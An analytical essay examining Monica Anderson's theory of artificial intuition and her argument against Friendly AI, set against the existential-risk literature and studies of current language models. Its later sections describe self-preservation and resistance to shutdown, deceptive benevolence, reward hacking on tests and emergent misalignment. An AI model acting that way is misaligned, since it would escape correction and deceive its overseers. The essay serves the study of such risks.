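# Monica Anderson's case against Friendly AI and existential-risk arguments

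## What was Friendly AI, and what did Monica Anderson mean by artificial intuition?

Monica Anderson is an independent AI researcher in Silicon Valley who holds that intelligence rests on intuition learned from experience, and that logic is a small and late addition to it. She was born in Sweden, has a master's degree in computer science from Linköping University, and spent more than twenty years building conventional AI. Her short online profile *Monica Anderson*, from 2013 or later, lists three expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) for checking product configurations at Cisco, and language-processing work for Google and several smaller firms. She began her own research on programs that understand language on 1 January 2001, according to her *Monica Anderson Biography*, from about 2024. She paid for it largely with income and stock options from Google, where she worked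 until 2006. In 2004 she founded Syntience Inc. to continue the research. She also ran more than a hundred AI meetups in the Bay Area over five years. She has no academic publications and has presented her ideas in blog posts, talks, videos and interviews.

Anderson used this theory of intelligence to argue against a well-known view of the dangers of AI. Friendly AI is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for advanced AI whose goals are designed from the start to benefit humans. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, promoted research on Friendly AI as a defence against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Anderson rejected the Institute's warnings in a 2010 essay. The Futurists' *Holistic Principles and AI* (2023), the published summary of a July 2023 podcast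 episode with Anderson, lists among her claims that alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is trivial.

### The argument for Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans, do not harm them, and are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. "Friendly" describes the AI's outward behaviour and does not imply a particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Because the definition covers systems far beyond the human level as well as those only just able to plan, Yudkowsky ruled out designs that depend on the AI staying dim or believing something false, since such tricks would fail in the long run. He also held that a cautious designer should assume nobody will be able to restrain the machine by force.

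Behind the proposal is an argument that starts with goals. In the simplest formal picture, a planning agent has a utility function U, a rule that gives every possible outcome o a score. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, the agent picks the action with the largest expected score:

Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The formula does not specify what U rewards. U could reward curing malaria or counting grains of sand, and human survival matters only if it affects the score.

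In a 2008 paper, AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the term "basic AI drives" for aims that serve almost any goal, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. For example, a machine built only to predict tomorrow's weather would predict better with more sensors, computers and electricity, and couldn't predict anything if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if no programmer gave it that aim.

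In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute's short public statement of its case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) cited Omohundro for the claim that many AIs will converge toward maximizing some goal. They dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction and argued that the danger was an AI indifferent to people. People need scarce resources to live, and a very capable AI may have other uses for them. If it could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and found that using this energy for something other than sustaining people better served its goals, humans would be unlikely to survive. They also argued that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because being destroyed would stop it from pursuing its goal, so good behaviour in the laboratory would be weak evidence of safety.

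Yudkowsky and colleagues argued against simply giving the machine human values, because the things people want for their own sake are extremely complicated and introspection does not reveal the complexity at a glance. A fixed list would also freeze morality at the time it was written, so an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. In 2001, Yudkowsky had already discussed a story that a sceptic might tell about an AI whose makers ask it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI converts the whole solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity along the way. The story shocks listeners because they know at once that this is unfriendly, and they rely on a great deal of unstated judgement to know it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that fully understood that judgement.

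In 2010, writers at the Institute suggested that an AI might learn human values by looking at people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. They preferred this to programming in a set of imperatives that had seemed good at the time. Friendly AI was therefore never just a plan to program in rules, and the claim that machines must learn from experience does not by itself contradict it.

The argument also requires a reason to act soon. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own design, and that the improved machine could then do the same, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that each improvement would make an AI better at finding the next one, but that returns might diminish because the easiest improvements come first. They conceded that the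 rate is hard to estimate but gave reasons to expect a high one. If software is the bottleneck, there may be surplus hardware to run many fast copies by the time somebody writes the right software. Also, nothing suggests that human brains are near the limit of what is possible, since humans are only the first species able to build a technological civilization. An AI that went quickly from human-level research ability to superintelligence could leave researchers and governments no time to develop safety measures. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades but were not confident of it.

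So the work on goals has to come first. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to choose, from an enormous range of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than add a conscience module to hold an AI back from what it prefers. They expected such a preference to last. They give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by his current values. In terms of the formula above, an agent scores any proposed rewrite of U by its present U, so the rewrite usually scores lower than keeping U. For that preference to last, the AI must correctly predict the results of its own modifications, perhaps through a million code changes in a row, and none of those changes can have catastrophic effects.

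Proponents of Friendly AI hoped to guarantee the AI's motives, since nobody can guarantee outcomes. A person who inspects Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, cannot tell that it will win, but might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. The argument relies heavily on this example, which is a favourable one because Deep Blue's programmers had written down what counts as winning. Getting the same assurance about a more capable machine would require finding its goal by inspecting it, and Anderson's theory of intelligence gives a reason to doubt that the machine will contain anything so legible.

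### Understanding before reasoning

The theory starts from the observation that most people are intelligent without any training in logic. They walk, talk, recognise their friends and climb stairs without deducing what to do from axioms.

In the profile mentioned above, Anderson explained this by separating understanding from reasoning. Understanding is instantaneous, parallel and subconscious, and it underlies language, vision and the control of movement. Reasoning is slow and sequential, and people use it for planning and in a few other kinds of situation. Reasoning also depends on understanding, because a person who does not know what the terms of a problem refer to cannot begin to reason about it. In Anderson's view, introspection misled early AI researchers. Because they could observe themselves reasoning but not understanding, they mistook reasoning for the whole of intelligence and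 tried to program it.

Anderson meant artificial intuition to supply the missing part. She used the name for an algorithm and, more broadly, for AI that acts on patterns learned from experience without logical models of the world. She described intelligence as emerging from "millions of nested micro-intuitions", which are nested in the sense that one feeds into the next. In reading, for instance, recognizing some letters helps a reader recognize a word, then a phrase, and then the situation the phrase describes. Each step is a small guess from past experience rather than a proof.

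Anderson's observation about everyday skill is hard to dispute, but she offered no measurement for her claim that understanding consumes over 99.9% of the brain's cycles. For support she cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which describes a fast, automatic kind of thought and a slow, deliberate kind. The book is awkward support, since much of it catalogues the errors that fast thought makes. This would not embarrass Anderson. *Experimental Epistemology*, an undated introduction to her later work, includes the maxim that all intelligences are fallible. Still, a machine that relies on artificial intuition will sometimes guess wrong, and even when it is right it will have no derivation to offer for its answer.

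### Reductionism and holism

Philosophers often use "reductionism" to mean explaining wholes by their parts. Anderson used "reductionism" and its opposite, "holism", to name two ways of solving problems. A reductionist solves a problem with a simplified explicit model, such as an equation or a set of rules, while a holist relies on experience of similar cases instead of a model.

Someone who wants to know when a stone dropped from a bridge will hit the water can use the formula t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 20-metre bridge, the answer is about two seconds. But before using the formula, the person has to decide that the height matters and that the stone's colour, the river's name and the light breeze do not. Anderson called this discarding of the irrelevant "epistemic reduction". She argued that science cannot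 start until somebody has done it, and that science has no equation for how to do it. In her view, a programmer who writes the model has already done the part that took intelligence, so AI researchers should concentrate on getting machines to perform the reduction themselves.

Anderson's most provocative slogan, that machine learning is not scientific, comes from this line of thought. She meant that understanding, learning and abstraction belong to epistemology, the study of knowledge, on which science itself rests. She was not calling the field unsound. The slogan is still overstated, because engineers train neural networks with explicit equations and judge the results by experiment, and Anderson herself recommended computer experiments to test theories of knowledge. Engineers do leave out an explicit model of the subject matter, such as English grammar or what makes a cat a cat.

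Anderson used another term, "Model Free Methods", for methods in which the system creates all its models of the problem domain through learning and the programmers supply none. This term can also mislead, because a "model free" system may still contain models it built itself.

Language was Anderson's own field, and a pair of sentences will do as a test case:

- Maria ate the pizza with a fork.
- Maria ate the pizza with olives.

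A programmer of the reductionist school writes grammar rules to parse sentences such as "Maria ate the pizza with a fork" and "Maria ate the pizza with olives". One rule lets the "with" phrase attach to the verb, so that it describes how Maria ate. Another lets it attach to the noun, so that it describes the pizza. Both rules fit both sentences, so the program produces two readings of each, including one in which the fork is a topping. The programmer then adds the facts that forks are tools for eating and olives are toppings. Those facts are enough for these two sentences, but the programmer has to add more to handle "with chopsticks", "with anchovies", "with her brother" or "with great reluctance".

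A system that learns patterns starts from a large body of text. That text describes people eating with forks much as it describes them cutting with knives, and it includes menus that list olives with pizza. The system interprets a new sentence by its resemblance to sentences in that text. It can handle "anchovies" without anyone having listed them, if the word has appeared in contexts similar to those of "olives".

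With the rule-based program, a person can trace every decision to a line in the program and repair a single fact without touching the rest. The program is predictable within its coverage but has nothing useful to offer outside it. The learned system has broader coverage and tolerates odd phrasing, but it has no rules to inspect, and a correction in one place may have effects in another. It is also weakest in unusual situations. If Maria's pizza really did come decorated with a plastic fork, the system would most likely conclude that she ate with the fork.

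### How Anderson's own networks learn

Anderson also built programs based on the theory. Their design differs from that of a large language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Engineers normally fix the size of such a network in advance, set its internal numbers at random, and then use a training procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in the direction that reduces the error.

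Syntience's *We Understand!* describes a "Deep Discrete Neuron Network" that starts out empty and adds "neurons" as needed while the program reads about five megabytes of plain text. Each neuron is a separate object in the programming language Java. According to Anderson's biography, the program reads single characters, whereas language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also uses what she calls Neural Darwinism instead of gradient descent. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain produces varied connections and keeps the useful ones. She holds that all useful novelty in the universe comes from variation and selection. Because the method doesn't follow a gradient, the graphics processors that companies use to train large models would not help it, and ordinary memory limits the network's size. Anderson owns a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory for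 this purpose. She has published a description of the algorithm but keeps the implementation as a trade secret.

Once the network has learned a language, a second program, Understanding Machine One (UM1), puts it to use. UM1 takes in a text and gives back the identifying numbers of the pseudo-neurons that the text reached. Two texts are alike if they reach many of the same ones. The measure here is the Jaccard distance, which for two sets A and B is

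1 − (number of members in both A and B) / (number of members in A or B or both).

If one message reaches neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another reaches 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of the six neurons, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Identical sets have distance 0, and sets with nothing in common have distance 1. A spam filter could compare a new message with old ones this way without anyone having to define spam. This is about as close as Anderson's published work comes to showing artificial intuition in operation.

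The only test results are Anderson's own. She reports that on a laptop the system learns enough English syntax in under five minutes to score 100% on her own classification test. She describes the test as simple but fair, with no trick questions and only sentences from outside the training text. She has put the code and test data online. UM1 processes almost a million characters a second, and half that on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer. She estimates that learning syntax this way takes about a millionth of the time and energy needed to train a GPT, one of OpenAI's language models.

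These results support only the narrow claim that a small, fast program can learn to sort simple sentences without anyone writing grammar rules for it. A perfect score on an easy test doesn't show where the system starts to fail, and Anderson reports no other program's score on the same sentences. She rightly concedes that the energy comparison is unfair, since a GPT holds conversations and her demonstration program does not. The program classifies sentences by syntax alone. Her algorithms for discovering synonyms and abstractions were "not quite working yet" when she wrote the biography, and she had no results to publish on generating text. Classifying by syntax is modest progress after 23 years for a theory whose central term is Understanding, though Anderson did most of the work alone and with little money.

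### From the first website to "The Red Pill"

The theory has changed little since Anderson first put it online. Her biography links to a 2007 blog on artificial intuition and to older videos. Ten years later she began a numbered series of essays on a new site, subtitled "AI Epistemology Experiments using Machine Learning". *Experimental Epistemology*, a directory entry by Ghost, the company whose software runs the site, dates the first three essays to June 2017: "Why AI Works" to the 12th, "Our Greatest Invention" to the 23rd and "Two Dirty Words" to the 26th. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, that same month, so Anderson had developed her account of why learned systems work before those models made the question famous.

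"The Red Pill of Machine Learning" is number seven in the series, and Anderson marks it as the most important. (The title alludes to the red pill in the film *The Matrix*, which shows the hero how things really are.) It claims that machine learning is not scientific, and numbers eight and nine describe the learning algorithm and UM1. According to an announcement by the Northwest AGI Forum, a discussion group, Anderson gave the group a 20-minute talk of the same title and was due to return some months later for a long question session. The short talk may have been part of an event that the group advertised as *Independent AGI Developers Monica Anderson and Stefan Reich Present their Works*, but this is a guess.

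The date of the talk is uncertain, but it was probably after June 2017, when the series began. The Forum's announcement mentions UM1 as a working cloud service, and Anderson's biography, from about 2024, describes her demonstration program as four years old. If that program is UM1, the return visit took place in 2020 or later, and the short talk not long before it.

Anderson still uses her old vocabulary on her current blog, *Zeroth Principles of AI*. Its posts include "AI Laughs At NP-Hardness" (August 2024), subtitled "Intelligence is fortunately not Scientific", and "Beyond Science" (May 2025), subtitled "Holism Will Dominate The 21st Century". She now distinguishes more sharply between older and newer AI. In the biography she describes twentieth-century and twenty-first-century AI as close to polar opposites, and complains that most people, even in the business, have not noticed. Her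 example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal is to make them. She assigns it to the old AI and calls it "now totally irrelevant".

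## Why did Anderson reject the Friendly AI argument in 2010?

On 15 December 2010, Anderson published "Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI" in *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication. This account of her reasoning relies on works that cite the essay. The most useful is *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), a long survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. They devote one sentence to the essay, in which they say Anderson suggests that the world is inherently unpredictable and that this limits how intelligent anything can effectively be.

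Anderson's theory of intelligence suggests two more objections. An AI that runs on intuition is not a logical optimizer with a utility function, so it might lack the basic AI drives, such as self-preservation. Also, a formal proof that an AI is friendly needs an explicit model of the world, and Anderson thinks intelligence mostly works without one. She may well have made both points in 2010, but Sotala and Yampolskiy's sentence includes neither, so here they are only inferences from her theory. The title of another of her essays in the same magazine, "Reduction Considered Harmful", fits the objection about models but is weak evidence that she made it.

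### A ceiling on intelligence

Sotala and Yampolskiy group Anderson with several writers who doubt that superintelligence is possible. Anderson argued that the world itself limits intelligence, because any mind can predict only so much of it. The others gave different reasons. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that programmers could keep improving indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch held that human minds are already universal reasoners, and that computers can at best speed up the experiments people need to test theories. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, argued that the distributed intelligence of a society always outmatches an individual.

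The premise is true in at least some cases. Suppose somebody wants to forecast the path of a pinball, and that any error in the forecast grows tenfold with each bounce. (The factor of ten is only for illustration.) If the error at the start is e, then after n bounces it is

e × 10ⁿ.

The forecast becomes useless when this error is as large as the table. If L is the table's length, that happens after about log₁₀(L/e) bounces, so a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only three bounces. A mind with vastly better instruments and more computing power could therefore forecast only slightly further ahead.

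*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also uses pinball as an example. Its author reasons that any limit on the best mind physics allows must also apply to every lesser mind, but finds it suspicious to assume that humans are already close to the maximum. This is the weak point in Anderson's premise, because a limit on every mind could still be far above human ability, and it makes AI safe only if humans are already very near it.

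A betting example shows how much a small amount of room can be worth. Suppose nobody, however intelligent, can predict some kind of event correctly more than 55% of the time, and that the best human predictors manage 52%. A gambler who makes n even-money bets of one unit, and wins each with probability p, gains on average

n × (2p − 1).

Over 1,000 bets, this comes to 40 units at 52% and 100 units at 55%. The chance of ending up behind is about one in ten at 52% and less than one in a thousand at 55%. Yet both gamblers are wrong nearly half the time, and someone who watched them place ten bets would have little chance of telling which was better.

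But an AI that tried to seize power might not get a second chance, whereas a gambler who loses a bet can place another. If a plan has twenty steps that each work 90% of the time, and any failure ruins it, the plan succeeds only about 12% of the time. Anderson's premise is strongest here, because unpredictability would protect people from such a plan.

The protection is weaker if the planner can see how each step turned out before choosing the next. In a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a reader notes that an expert pinball player doesn't need to predict the ball's whole path, only to keep it where the flippers can still control it. Similarly, people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by developing ways to handle whatever comes. Some environments are also predictable by design. Engineers work hard to make computers do the same thing every time, and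 one of Omohundro's worries was an AI that breaks into other machines.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply to this group of sceptics that an AI need not be much more intelligent than humans to be dangerous. It could copy itself many times, and the copies might coordinate better than people do. An AI that thought twice as fast as any human would, other things being equal, win at intellectual tasks with a time limit, and could use the extra time to study and gain experience. Sotala was at MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, so the reply does not come from a neutral party. It is still a good reply to Anderson, because copying and speed would be advantages even if no machine could predict the world better than a human expert. But it addresses only how powerful an AI could be, and many fast copies of a harmless AI would still be harmless.

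### From no logic to no drives

Omohundro's machine avoids being switched off because it deduces that this would defeat its goal. A machine that runs on artificial intuition has no explicit goal and does not derive conclusions, so it seems to have no way to acquire this drive for self-preservation.

The closest match to this in Anderson's record is from 2023, when the published summary of her interview on The Futurists included the claim that malevolent behaviour must be intentionally programmed. Anne Jenkins took a similar view in 2003. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, she thought a machine would act against humans only if someone programmed it to value itself over them, though she did consider AGI a real concern. Anderson's word "malevolent" does not cover the Institute's main worry, which was indifference rather than malice.

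The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues that the frightening scenarios depend on an assumed logical design, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". His essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, from 2013 or later, discusses an imaginary AI whose programmers tell it to maximize human pleasure and which puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The assumed design has symbols with clear meanings, rules for combining them, explicit goal statements and an expected utility function. An AI with this design also trusts its own conclusions absolutely, so it continues the drip when its programmers protest.

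In Loosemore's alternative, "Swarm Relaxation", the mind consists of many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, which keep changing state to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single badly worded goal can therefore decide the outcome. One constraint might favour the drip because it would produce pleasure, but thousands would count against it, because people are screaming, doctors call it assault, and nobody who asks for happiness means this.

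The mathematics of such networks is less comforting than it sounds. In a simple version, each unit i has a state s(i) of +1 or −1. The connection w(i,j) between two units is positive if they should agree and negative if they should differ. One at a time, units switch state if switching increases the total

Σ w(i,j) × s(i) × s(j), summed over all pairs.

Each unit responds only to its own connections, and no part of the network calculates the total. But the total never falls, and the network eventually settles where switching any one unit would not raise it. The network therefore maximizes the total, at least locally, without calculating it. This does not make the network a dangerous agent, because the total measures how well its own states fit together, not outcomes in the world. But a system without a written utility function may still optimize something.

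Loosemore also counts the examples of each design that work at the human level. He finds none of the logical kind and about seven billion of the swarm kind, namely people. This is a fair point against anyone who speaks confidently about logical AGI, but it also counts against the inference that a system that doesn't run on logic has no drives. On Anderson's account, people rely almost entirely on intuition, yet they lock their doors, save money, fight for their lives and, in a few cases, seize countries.

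One can answer that people inherited these motives from ancestors who needed them to survive, and that a program trained on text has no such ancestors. This is a much better argument, but it is about how a system was trained rather than whether it uses logic. Omohundro's argument is likewise about what an agent pursues, regardless of whether it computes by rules or by patterns. Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch coffee by strengthening whatever it did in successful runs. In some runs a person presses the off switch, and the robot brings no coffee. In others the robot happens to take a route away from the switch, and it succeeds. Training strengthens the habit of taking that route, so the robot learns to avoid being switched off without any deduction or concept of survival. The engineers could prevent this, for instance by discarding the interrupted runs, but they would have to think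 of doing so.

Organizations also pursue goals without a central logical optimizer. AGI researcher Ben Goertzel published his critique, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), less than seven weeks before Anderson's essay. In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's critique, a commenter pointed to corporations that seek money without creating value and political parties that care more about campaign funds than about issues. The commenter added that arguably none of them is as intelligent as a well-educated person, yet people still cannot stop them.

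One part of Omohundro's case does depend on something like formal rationality. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize it as the claim that agents which break certain axioms of rational choice have weaknesses that others can exploit. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with its original drink and three pennies fewer. Omohundro expected an AI that understood this, and wanted to act efficiently, to rewrite itself to behave more like a rational economic agent. A defender of artificial intuition has a stronger reply to this part of the case. People have inconsistent preferences and mostly get by, perhaps because they notice the pattern and stop trading, and few of them try to turn themselves into utility maximizers. A learned system might also function well enough with inconsistent preferences and not try to remove them. But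 it could still resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

Anderson is surely right that a program like UM1 has no dangerous drives, because it takes in a text and returns a set of numbers and does not choose actions in the world. To extend this conclusion to every learned system, Anderson would have to show that such systems will not pursue goals even when people train them to get things done. Sotala and Yampolskiy call the idea that AGIs would have no motive to act against humans "intuitively appealing", but think there are strong theoretical arguments against it. They allow that the right design might partly work around the drives, but warn that the mechanisms inside a complex system may interact in unforeseen ways and leave it with goals its makers did not intend.

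More recent writers have continued the dispute. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that future AI will be different from present AI and, unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, will ruthlessly pursue goals without caring whether even its own programmers live or die. On that view, mild behaviour from one kind of learned system is poor evidence about the next kind. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes an argument that would hold even if Anderson were entirely right on this point. In his view, the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give people, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. For example, a perfectly obedient machine with no drives of its own could help someone design a plague. Nielsen argues that people who find a rogue AI implausible have mistakenly dismissed existential risk along with it.

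### Proofs need a model

If a learned system might pursue goals, it would be good to prove that it pursues the right ones. Anderson's distinction between reductionism and holism is most persuasive on this point.

A proof about a program's effects is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. A programmer can prove that a thermostat will keep the heating on whenever its sensor reads below 20 degrees. If someone opens a window next to the sensor in January, the theorem remains true, but the far side of the room overheats because the programmer left the window out of the model. Anderson calls this choice of what to leave out epistemic reduction. The programmer makes it before writing the proof, and the proof cannot show whether it was right.

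For friendliness, the model would also have to include what is good for people. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, who warned that moral philosophers have found no satisfactory way to formalize human values. For example, a machine that maximized the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains to make their preferences very easy to satisfy. A correct proof that the machine maximizes satisfaction would therefore not show that it is good for people.

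Proponents of Friendly AI had a partial answer, since they hoped to guarantee the AI's motives rather than its effects on the world. But guaranteeing motives raises difficulties in logic. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open research problems from about 2011, includes the problem of an agent that considers a radical change to its own decision mechanism. Yudkowsky had argued that existing decision theories have trouble with this case because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

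Roughly, the problem arises when an AI that accepts only what it can prove builds a successor that uses the same proof system. Ideally, before switching the successor on, the AI would prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if a standard formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So the AI cannot verify an equally powerful successor in this straightforward way.

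The same list includes the question of whether a new decision theory might let researchers predict the behaviour of an AI that lacks a transparent utility function. Supporters of the formal programme therefore knew that they might not get a machine whose goals they could inspect. The objection about models is still a serious challenge to their hopes of proof. Mathematicians can prove narrower claims about software, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, but "this machine will be good for humanity" is a far broader claim.

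None of this shows that learned systems are safe. If their safety cannot be proven, the Institute could reasonably have treated that as a reason not to build powerful ones. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky had pointed out that research might show broad classes of AGI designs to be fundamentally unsafe. They add that it would be better to learn this before people invest heavily in such designs.

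The alternative to proof is to build systems, watch them go wrong and correct them. This works only if the mistakes are survivable and leave time to learn. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that if AI becomes powerful gradually, researchers might solve ethical problems one at a time without a complete theory of human values. If unpredictability slowed the growth of intelligence near the human level, as Anderson's ceiling implies, there would be more time for correction. This is probably the best way to combine the two objections, although the ceiling would not slow an AI that gained power through easily made copies or faster hardware.

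### How sure did Anderson need to be?

Anderson's title, "Problem Solved", makes a strong claim. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that ignoring the risk altogether requires a confident belief that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. Anderson's argument depends on the second of these. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AGI with asteroids. By one estimate, an impact that threatens civilization happens every hundred thousand years. This gives a chance of less than 0.1% in the next century, yet people generally think asteroid defence is worth studying. The comparison makes the case for AI safety research look somewhat stronger than it is, because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth and nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes. Still, it shows that a plausible reason to doubt the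 danger is not enough to dismiss it.

Goertzel's claim was weaker than the one in Anderson's title. He distinguished the statement that AGI is a potential existential risk from what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea". He complained that he could not find a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he constructed one. In his version, if someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably become superhuman very fast, and the result will probably be a mind that does not fit well enough with complex, fragile human values to keep people around. He thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

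Goertzel also came to doubt guarantees, but he did not share Anderson's confidence. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* reports his belief that nobody can create friendly AI with current human knowledge. He suggested that people might instead build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers, to hold back other AIs until someone had solved the safety problems.

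Anderson's argument differs most from Loosemore's and Goertzel's in its first step. In 2012 the two men published a chapter together titled "Why an intelligence explosion is probable". They expected machines to far surpass human intelligence, but objected to the Institute's account of what such machines would be like. Anderson, in the one argument that Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to her, held that the world would prevent any mind from surpassing human intelligence by that much.

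## What has Anderson said about alignment since large language models arrived, and does the evidence agree?

On 7 July 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The Futurists published their 52-and-a-half-minute interview with Anderson. They provided no transcript, so the only written record is a one-paragraph description. According to the description, Anderson explains why alignment is trivial, why malevolent behaviour must be intentionally programmed, and why small syntax models outperform large language models. The description is in the show's words and omits her explanations.

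The Futurists also list the claims that AI may be more impartial than a jury and that licensed professions will require AI. So Anderson can't have meant that alignment is trivial because AI will never do anything important.

Anderson's biography adds little beyond a link to a three-minute silent video on alignment, which summarizes a post on her blog. Her theory suggests how the argument might go, though this is a reconstruction and she may have argued differently. A machine with an explicit goal does what the goal literally specifies, so the programmer has to word it exactly right. But if a machine has learned from human text, it has also learned what people usually mean, including what would appal them, so it may be enough to ask it for what one wants. And if it has no explicit goals, malice could only come from somebody who put it there.

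Anderson's claim that alignment is trivial is new. In 2010 she argued that an unpredictable world limits how intelligent anything can be. Alignment could be trivial even without that limit, and then it would matter much less how intelligent machines became. Anderson seems to have taken the success of language models as confirmation of her older views. In the opening of "Beyond Science", she writes that the difference between reductionism and holism has been her main message since 2005 and has "suddenly, but not unexpectedly" become critical knowledge.

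In early 2025 Anderson published "It Takes A Species To Raise An AI" and "AI Ethics", subtitled "Start From Epistemology". In "LLMs Are Not", from April, she argues that large language models are misnamed, because a model in her sense is a simplification of reality that humans can understand. This argument makes her position on alignment harder to defend. If nobody can understand a language model the way they understand an equation, nobody can check its goals by looking inside, and developers have to judge it mainly by its behaviour. Her dated statements end with "Beyond Science", which appeared on 5 May 2025 and was still the latest issue of her newsletter about a year later.

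### Knowing what people want

Anderson's broadest claim has held up well. Developers made today's AI by training networks on data, and hand-written logic of the kind she programmed early in her career contributed little. Even people who worry about alignment agree. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* says that early researchers failed to find a theory of cognition, and that engineers now build huge networks without trying to understand minds. Anderson's slogan that machine learning is not scientific makes a similar point, but she finds this liberating, while the essay's author finds it worrying.

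*alignment is proven tractable* argues that discussions of AI risk from before about 2022 relied on the premise that nobody could convey human values to a computer, and that language models have made this premise false. In a story by Yudkowsky, an AI converts the solar system into computing material to solve the Riemann hypothesis. If asked whether this would be acceptable, a current language model will say no and explain why. The essay somewhat exaggerates the old premise, since writers at the Singularity Institute had suggested that an AI might learn values by observing people. It concludes only that the problem has become tractable, and warns against treating it as solved.

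In the forum post *Alignment is not* that *hard*, sammyboiz (2025) comes closer to Anderson's view. The post credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers those people prefer. It calls worries about paperclip maximizers "increasingly irrelevant in practice" and points to how well models now reason about ethics.

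An AI could use its knowledge of human values to serve people or to manipulate them, as a con artist uses an understanding of what people want. How an AI behaves is therefore better evidence of its alignment than the opinions it expresses.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* defines the "trivial" world as one in which developers only have to train away problems they can easily detect, such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers grade it. Its author warns that developers could still fail in that world, which would be particularly embarrassing. The author is quite positive about how well developers have aligned current models but remains very worried about future ones. By this definition, Anderson may be right about many of the failures that developers can measure, but the claim is much weaker for failures they don't notice.

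### Behaviour that nobody programmed

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and gets code with a security hole, without any warning. The examples contained no opinions about humanity. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, and in some it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

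The researchers also ran a version in which the user explains that the insecure code is for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it did not give nasty answers on other subjects. The model trained on the first set of examples had apparently learned something from the bad intent they implied.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that malevolent behaviour must be intentionally programmed, because the researchers had supplied bad code and were surprised by the model's hostility to humans. A defender of Anderson could correctly reply that somebody chose to train on harmful examples, and that the rate of bad answers depended on the questions and varied considerably between models. The model also only wrote about enslaving people, which is far from trying to do it.

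Anderson's own principles point to a more ordinary way for bad behaviour to arise. She holds that all useful novelty comes from variation and selection, and selection can also favour novelties that nobody wants. Suppose engineers train a model to write programs and reward it by the share of tests that its program passes. Honest attempts pass 30% of the tests on average. Copying the expected answers into the program passes all of them, and at first the model does this in one attempt out of a hundred. In a simple model of selection, each round multiplies how common a behaviour is by its reward and then rescales the total to 100%. After n rounds, the odds of cheating are

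(1/99) × (1/0.3)ⁿ.

The model cheats in about 55% of attempts after four rounds and in more than 99% after eight. Real training adjusts the numbers inside a network, which is messier, but it also makes cheating more likely. The cheating arises because the engineers wrote tests that a cheat could pass, not because they programmed it.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that this kind of training can produce models that understand how they will earn reward and take extreme actions to get it, whatever the developers intended. As a remedy, the essay suggests giving a model robust values before this training starts, so that it might treat the exercises as a way to develop skills it will later use for things it cares about. Anderson might like this remedy because it relies on what the model has learned rather than on a list of prohibitions. But developers would have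 to pay attention to the model's internal state, which is difficult if they cannot understand it.

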